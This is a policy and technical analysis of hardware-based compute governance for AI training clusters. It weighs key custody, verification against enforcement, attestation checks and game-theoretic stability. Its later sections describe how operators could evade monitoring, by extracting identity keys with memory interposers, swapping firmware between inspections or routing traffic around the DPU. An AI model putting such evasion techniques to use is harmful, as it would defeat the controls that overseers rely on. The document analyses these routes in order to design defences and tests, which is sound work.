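| NVIDIA, 2022 | Vendor | Hackers stole two Windows signing certificates | Several kinds of malware, no count of victims | Hardware storage |
| MSI, 2023 | Vendor | Hackers stole keys along with source code | Firmware keys for 57 products, Boot Guard keys for 166 | Hardware storage and spare fuses |
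| Storm-0558, 2023 | Cloud operator | Hackers obtained an old key by an unknown route | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Regular key replacement |
| PKfail, 2024 | Firmware supplier and manufacturers | Manufacturers sold devices with test keys, one of which leaked | Almost 850 device models | A separate key for each manufacturer |
| Clevo, 2025 | Manufacturer | An update package contained private keys | 11 listed firmware versions | Hardware storage |
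| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Vendor | A court ordered Apple to write and sign software | One phone | A second signer outside US control |
| Apple and the UK, since 2025 | Vendor | A secret notice demanded access to encrypted data | Potentially iCloud users worldwide | Outside review of software changes |
| Google and Huawei, from 2019 | Software supplier | US law restricted support | New Huawei phones | A second source of updates |

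The table shows how each failure can happen but not how often. Every key holder in it is a company, mainly because companies hold nearly all firmware keys, so the table is not evidence that a regulator would be safer. Governments also lose secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Researchers can find leaked firmware keys by searching public files, but a key that an intelligence agency has secretly copied may never appear in any list.

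A hardware security module like those ICANN uses would probably have prevented the MSI and Clevo leaks, because in both cases the keys were in files that someone could copy. It might also have protected Microsoft's key, but nobody can be sure without knowing how the hackers got it. A module would not have helped Apple against the FBI, since Apple would have used its own module to obey the order. It also doesn't stop a vendor from deliberately signing harmful code, as researchers suspected in the case of the Newag trains.

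Logging helps mainly by revealing failures. A key holder's own signing log does not record what a thief signs with a stolen key on another computer. A card could close that gap by rejecting any firmware that lacks proof of being in a public transparency log. The thief would then have to publish the forged firmware or bypass the log. This could also expose an exemption the holder was forced to sign, though the log would need operators in several countries so that no single government could silence them all. Microsoft's case suggests also giving logs to the people at risk, since a customer's alert caught what Microsoft had missed.

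If Microsoft had retired its 2016 key on schedule, the tokens forged in 2023 would not have worked unless the hackers had also stolen the new key. Regular replacement limits how long a stolen key is useful, even if nobody notices the theft. But a mistake during replacement can cause an outage, which is why Microsoft stopped replacing its keys. A custodian would need to practise replacing keys on a small number of cards, and the cards would need either spare fuses or an offline root key that certifies short-lived keys for everyday signing.

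Under split control, the leaked MSI keys would not have been enough on their own, as long as someone else kept the second key. But if the vendor and operator must both sign, as Caliptra allows, an operator with a stolen vendor key can remove a compute limit by itself. A second signer under the same government would not have protected Apple from a court order either. Split control can also make refusal more likely, as the k-of-n calculations showed.

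### Evidence that could rank the holders

To compare how often different holders lose keys, researchers would need to know how many keys each type of holder had and for how long, as well as how many it lost. A long record without a known theft is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a holder has the same chance *p* of losing its key each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* years without a loss is:

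(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

ICANN has managed the DNS root key for about 16 years with no publicly known theft. Even if the chance of theft were 17% a year, ICANN would have about a 5% chance of going 16 years without one. Researchers would need about 60 years without a theft to rule out a yearly risk above 5% with 95% confidence, and about 300 years to rule out a risk above 1%. They could reach these totals sooner by combining the records of many similar custodians, but only if the custodians reported thefts honestly.

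Recovery is easier to test. Each candidate could rehearse recovering from the theft of its key on a few hundred real cards. Observers would measure how long the candidate took to notice a forged signature, issue a new key and make every card reject the old one. The test should include an operator that tries to keep the old key working, because ordinary recovery plans assume that the device's owner will cooperate.

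To show how often they are forced to use their keys, holders could publish how many government demands they receive and how many they obey, after a delay if the law requires one. Lawyers in each country would also have to establish whether a holder could refuse a secret order or tell the other key holders about it. Counting known orders would not be enough, because the countries with the fewest might have the strictest secrecy laws. Tracking refusals to sign would require a record of every update each holder was asked to sign, how long the holder took to answer and its reason for any delay.

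Auditors could test for careless approval by hiding an exemption for one customer in a realistic firmware update and giving the update to reviewers at a vendor, a cloud operator, a regulator and a shared body, all with the same deadline. The share of hidden exemptions each group caught, and the time it spent on harmless updates, would give a fairer comparison than any collection of past scandals.

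## Whether outsiders should push policy or only check compliance

An outside body could leave the operator in control of the DPU and ask only for proof of what the cards are running. It would then have no firmware or policy key to lose, and no government could order it to sign anything with one. Aarne and Petrie call this approach verification. Operators may use their hardware as they like, but others can ask them to prove that they are following the rules and can punish those who break them or refuse to answer. Under enforcement, the hardware itself blocks the forbidden use. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as an optional layer on top of verification, so the same card could support either.

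### One limit, two kinds of mistake

Suppose the operator of the example cluster starts a job on 5,000 accelerators without a permit. Under enforcement, the cards block it. Under verification, the job runs and the cards record it. The regulator sees the record, asks for the permit and then goes to court. If that takes a week, the job will have done as much computing as a lawful job on 1,000 accelerators does in five weeks.

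The rule can also stop a job that complies with the limit. For example, a university might be training a model on 960 accelerators. Over several weeks, technicians replace 45 that have failed, but the management software adds the new ones to the declared list without deleting the old ones, so the list grows to 1,005 entries. When the job next restarts, the cards withhold their keys and the training stops. If the operator needs twelve hours to find the error, it loses about $35,000 in rent at $3 per accelerator-hour. Under verification, the cards would report the same wrong number, but the training would continue while the operator showed the regulator the 45 failed accelerators.

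Petrie and Aarne make it a design goal to keep false alarms rare, but they set no target rate. If one lawful job in 200 triggered a twelve-hour stop like this one, a cluster that ran 2,400 jobs a year would have twelve stops, costing about $415,000, or 0.16% of its yearly rent. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would notice an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, so occasional false alarms seem tolerable. A counting error in a new firmware version is more worrying because it could stop every large job at once.

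The case for enforcement is strongest where punishment doesn't work. Petrie and colleagues mention terrorist groups, which may not care about penalties, and powerful states, which can resist them. A company that expects one training run to make it the market leader might also accept a fine. Verification works best on an operator that has a lot to lose and expects to stay in business.

### How a card proves what it is running

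An inspector could use attestation to check all 2,500 DPUs in the cluster automatically. Each check would have five steps:

1. **Challenge.** The inspector sends the card a fresh random number and asks for its firmware measurements, settings and job records.
2. **Signed measurement.** The card combines its firmware hashes with the current limit, the job records and the random number, and signs the result with its identity key.
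3. **Certificate chain.** The card sends a certificate that vouches for its identity key. A second certificate vouches for the key that signed the first, and so on up to a root certificate that the inspector already trusts. The inspector checks every signature and confirms that nobody has revoked a certificate.
4. **Comparison.** The inspector looks for the firmware hashes on a list of approved versions and checks that the limit is still 1,000.
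5. **Decision.** If everything matches, the card passes. An unknown hash, a limit of 20,000 or no reply at all leads to questions, then to a visit and possibly a penalty.

The report needs to state the limit separately from the firmware's hash, because an operator could change a policy file stored outside the firmware without changing the hash. An operator could pass a check, load other firmware and restore the approved version before the next check. Checking at unpredictable times would make this riskier for the operator. The card could also keep a restart count that nobody can lower and include it in each report. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they are off, so that owners have to explain the gaps to inspectors.

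The inspector also needs a report from every card. Petrie and Aarne describe software from EQTY Lab and Mithril Security that is meant to give a credible record of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY's version, keys inside the processor and accelerator sign a record of the software that the machine first loads, along with a session key that signs any code and data it loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check the developer's account against them. But the developer can train a second model with ordinary software that keeps no record. In the example cluster, 2,200 perfect reports would leave 300 cards unaccounted for, and those cards serve 1,200 accelerators, enough for an illegal job.

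For this reason, verification needs a register of each card's owner and location. Enforcement could in theory work without a register, but only if nobody could tamper with the cards or obtain ungoverned hardware. Aarne and Petrie think this condition is very unlikely to hold when states first rely on the technology.

If the card checked its own records to protect the operator's privacy, as flexHEG would, the inspector would have to trust the firmware that did the checking. That would make the list of approved firmware even more important.

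### Who vouches for the cards and the firmware

Outsiders who only verify compliance don't need a signing key, but someone must still control which identity keys are certified and which firmware hashes are acceptable. If NVIDIA controls both, an inspector who checks BlueField cards is largely relying on NVIDIA to vouch for its own products.

Petrie and Aarne suggest dividing the first job among the parties that monitor the factory. Each would publish its own table of device keys, and outsiders would compare the tables. For example, American, Chinese and Swiss observers could each record the serial number and public key of every card that leaves the production line. If the American table contained a card that the other two did not, an inspector would suspect that someone had added an imitation.

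The tables would not expose a factory employee who had copied a card's private key. All three would still list the correct public key, and a thief could use the copy to sign reports as that card. The parties would also need a rule for when the tables disagree. Requiring a card to appear in all three would let one government discredit a rival's genuine cards by deleting them from its own table, while requiring only two would let two governments certify a false card together. An inspector who kept old copies of the tables could see who had changed an entry and when. No outside observers were at the factory when the cards already in use were made, so for those cards inspectors would probably have to start from NVIDIA's records.

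Firmware approval is easier to share under verification than under enforcement. Under enforcement, the key holders must agree before a card installs an update, so voting rules matter a great deal. Inspectors who only check compliance don't have to agree, so a US regulator could accept version 8 while a Chinese agency rejected it, and each could press the operator separately. No inspector could stop the cluster by losing a key or refusing to use one. But each inspector would need experts who could read the code, or would have to rely on someone else's list of approved versions.

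### What Apple's public log reveals

Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows how far publication can go. Since 2024, Apple has used this service to process AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designs the chips, signs the software and runs the servers, so it has the same roles as AWS does with Nitro. It also promises that its own staff cannot read users' requests.

Apple records the measurements of every production version of the server software in a transparency log. The log is append-only, so anyone who has kept an earlier copy can detect a deleted or altered entry. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation, and it sends the data only if the software is in the log. When Apple introduced the service, it promised to publish the software images within 90 days of logging them. Researchers can run the software in a test environment on a Mac, and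 Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws.

This makes a secret version much harder to use. If Apple built software that copied one politician's requests, it would have to list that version publicly or the politician's phone would reject the server. If inspectors accepted only logged versions, a DPU vendor with a similar log could not secretly give one customer firmware that ignored the 1,000-accelerator limit.

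A log entry is only a fingerprint of the software, though. Researchers must still find the hidden function in the published image, and Apple has released source code for only some components. Ninety days would also be too long for a compute limit, since an operator could finish a large training run before anyone outside had seen the firmware. Users must also trust Apple's chips to measure the software correctly, Apple's certificates to identify real servers, and Apple's iPhone software to perform the check.

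The iPhone can also withhold the data that the server needs, which a regulator that only receives reports cannot do. The DPUs could do what the phone does by refusing to share session keys with any card whose firmware is not in the log. This would be a form of enforcement that does not require a regulator to send commands to the cards.

### Three attacks on hardware in the attacker's hands

These checks fail if the operator can extract a card's identity key or change its memory without detection. In 2025, researchers published three such attacks on confidential computing. Confidential computing protects a program and its data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the owner is not supposed to read. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and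 the customer who controls the data. Compute governance needs a similar separation on the DPU.

The attackers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Result | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key that signs attestations | Intel called it out of scope |
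| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Gained access to protected memory | Both called it out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys and defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation | Both called it out of scope |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that second-hand electronics were enough to build the first device. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, among others, built the second. According to KU Leuven, someone with access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The weakness is in the hardware design, so a software update cannot easily fix it.

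TEE.fail is the most relevant attack here because it worked on newer systems and affected a second company's product. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. The researchers could use the processor's attestation key to break the accelerator's attestation too. A DPU's report could have the same problem if it depended on evidence from a less secure chip nearby.

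Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It said it had never promised that its memory encryption would fully protect against physical attackers, though newer processors have an integrity mode that can help against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the TEE.fail result and says the company plans no mitigation. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes for a different physical attack that was also out of scope, with releases from December 2025.

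The vendors' position makes sense for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly needs to know that the server is in a guarded building. Intel notes that platform owners can prove which machines they control, but if AWS proved that a server was in its own data centre, a regulator would learn only that the party with a motive to cheat also had physical access.

None of the three attacks targeted a DPU. A card that never moved its identity key outside the main chip could resist this method of stealing it, although the limit and the job list might still be in ordinary memory. To fake reports from the 1,250 cards behind a job on 5,000 accelerators, the operator would also need a key from every card, as long as the inspector noticed when two reports used the same identity. At an hour per card, eight technicians could finish in about a month. A large company could easily afford that, but it would have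 to make sure all eight kept the secret.

### Traffic that never reaches the card

An operator could evade the DPU without attacking it by installing a second, ordinary network card in each server and sending the illegal job's traffic through that. The DPU would still correctly report that its firmware was genuine and that it had carried no oversized job. Attestation can show what a card is running, but not whether the card is the server's only network connection.

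Even when the card is installed honestly, it is far from most of the data. Petrie and Aarne give figures for NVIDIA's H100: about 3,000 gigabytes per second to the accelerator's own memory, 900 over NVLink and 128 over the path toward the wider network. A guarantee processor on the network card sits on the slowest of these paths, which makes the engineering easier, but the card has to infer what is happening on the other two or read the accelerator's memory directly.

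Other measurements could expose a bypass. If 5,000 accelerators used full power for a week while their DPUs reported almost no traffic, an inspector would have good reason to check the cables. Petrie and Aarne like power measurements because an operator would find them hard to falsify without physical changes. For now, though, such a mismatch wouldn't prove a violation, because the accelerators might be running thousands of small lawful jobs. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use, and no systematic test of workload-classification software against an operator trying to fool it.

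### Seals, enclosures and visits

Verification needs less physical protection than enforcement. Petrie and Aarne say a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, because inspectors only need to discover interference afterwards. Enforcing a promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rule. They suggest a voltage surge from charged capacitors, among other methods. A false alarm would then destroy expensive hardware instead of pausing a job.

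Seals and cameras like those inspectors use for nuclear material could reveal tampering. A more advanced enclosure would derive the card's secret key from the electrical properties of its walls, so cutting a wall would destroy the key. None of these measures is perfect, and Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. But an operator would have to defeat a great many without a mistake.

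The chance of discovery depends largely on how many cards the operator tampers with. If it altered 1,250 of its 2,500 DPUs and an inspector examined ten at random, the chance of finding at least one altered card would be about 99.9%. If it altered only 25, perhaps to pass data between officially separate jobs, the chance would fall to about 10%. The inspector would need to examine around 250 cards to raise it to 93%. These figures assume that the inspector can recognise an altered card, but an interposer removed before the inspection might leave no visible trace.

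Sealing whole racks would also prevent many bypasses, because the inspector could check every cable that leaves a rack. But it would make maintenance harder. The example cluster fills about 139 racks of 72 accelerators each. If 5% of the accelerators failed each year and each repair meant opening a rack, inspectors would have to supervise about 500 openings a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a sealed unit can keep working after a few failures.

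Stronger enclosures exist for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and know of no public break of any of them. But an AI accelerator can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure must let air or liquid through without letting an attacker in. Petrie and Aarne also think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Ansari therefore argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than prevent it entirely.

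### Which power is easier to abuse

Aarne and Petrie think verification gives governments less opportunity for abuse because it adds no new way to switch anything off. The operator knows what each report contains and can refuse an illegal demand. A government that only received reports could not quietly stop a critic's cluster by withholding its operating licence. It would need some other means, such as a court order, and the operator could keep working while it appealed.

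An operator's right to refuse to report may mean little in practice, because a government that controlled chip exports could make reporting a condition of supply, much as NVIDIA did with Fleet Intelligence. Reports can also become surveillance if officials keep asking for more detail. Verification is still a safer power to give a government than pushing policy, because an operator that is overruled has to give up information but keeps control of its data centre.

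### Which agreement would last longer

Between rival states, the question is whether one of them would gain by breaking the agreement first. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an AI race is worth *U*. If the agreement collapses, there is a probability *D* that the race ends in catastrophe for both. If it doesn't, the first to break the agreement wins with probability *W*. Losing is worth nothing. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement if:

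*U* × (1 − *D*) × *W* < 1

With *U* at 1.5 and *D* at 10%, the agreement holds as long as *W* is below about 74%. If *D* is greater than 1 − 1/*U*, which is one in three here, cheating doesn't pay even for a side that is sure to win the race. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/*U*, which is correct only when *U* is 2.)

Verification should keep *W* close to 50%, because once the cards report a violation or stop reporting, the other side can immediately use its own unrestricted accelerators. Under enforcement, a state that has secretly found a way around the rule may have months in which its rival's hardware is still restricted. With invented numbers, cheating is worthwhile under enforcement if *W* is 80%, which gives 1.08, but not under verification if *W* is 55%, which gives 0.74.

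The result depends heavily on how much each side wants to win. If *U* is 2, the agreement fails once *W* reaches 56%, barely better than even odds. The model also leaves out mistakes. A false alarm under verification could do far more damage than a stopped job if a state treated a faulty list of 1,005 accelerators as proof of cheating and abandoned the agreement.

The main reply in favour of enforcement is that verification leaves a defector free to act at once. Under verification, every participant keeps a large stock of unrestricted accelerators, which Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang". The operator of the example cluster could combine all 10,000 accelerators into one job as soon as its government left the agreement. Under enforcement, the government would first have to break into the cards or build ungoverned chips, which would give its rivals time to respond if they noticed.

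Aarne and Petrie accept that a verification agreement could collapse very quickly. They add that a more dangerous collapse would raise *D*, giving both sides a stronger reason to avoid it. This argument is logically sound but not very comforting, because it relies on governments judging the danger correctly. They would prefer enforcement if a few hours of cheating could give one side a decisive advantage, but in April 2025 they did not find this plausible. Faster AI progress would make that judgment less safe.

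They also describe a compromise in which the hardware blocks the most dangerous training and operators report on the rest. On the example cluster, the cards could refuse any unpermitted job above 5,000 accelerators and report those between 1,000 and 5,000. The university's faulty list would then lead to a question from the regulator, while an attempt to use the whole cluster would fail.

The case for verification is stronger within one country. If AWS breaks the rule, a regulator can fine the company, revoke its licence to operate or send inspectors with a court order, so it does not have to start a race.

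### Tests that could settle the dispute

The most useful test would be an independent attack on DPUs that the operator fully controls. A team would receive a small cluster with a scaled-down limit on job size, all the administrator passwords, physical access and several months to run an oversized job while every card reported compliance. The team should try stealing keys, altering firmware and routing traffic around the cards, and record the cost and time per card. The most important result would be whether compromising one card made it easy to compromise the next thousand. If each card needed hours of physical work, random inspections could probably protect either enforcement or compliance checking. A software flaw that compromised every card at once would be especially dangerous under enforcement, because the attacker could exceed the limit while rivals might still be bound by it.

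The vendor would have to cooperate, because such work is difficult from outside, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) shows. The researchers had to piece the design together from scattered disclosures, and only one component, the driver module that runs in the operating system's kernel, was open source. They tested what they could reach and speculated about the rest. A red team with the same limits might miss a flaw that a well-funded state would find. Aarne and Petrie recommend giving security researchers randomly chosen devices, so that a vendor cannot supply specially prepared ones.

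A second test could measure false alarms without stopping anyone's work. The cards would run the enforcement code but only record which jobs they would have blocked. If they flagged none of 600 lawful jobs, researchers could be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was below about 0.5%, at least for similar jobs. The sample should include hardware failures, restarts and last-minute changes to job lists, because those are likely to cause mistakes.

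Regulators could also test their own speed. An operator would start an oversized job without telling the inspectors the date, and observers would time how long it took to notice the job, confirm the violation and get it stopped. If this took an hour, blocking would add little for a training run that lasts months. If it took six weeks, a regulator that relied on reports alone would often step in after the model was finished.
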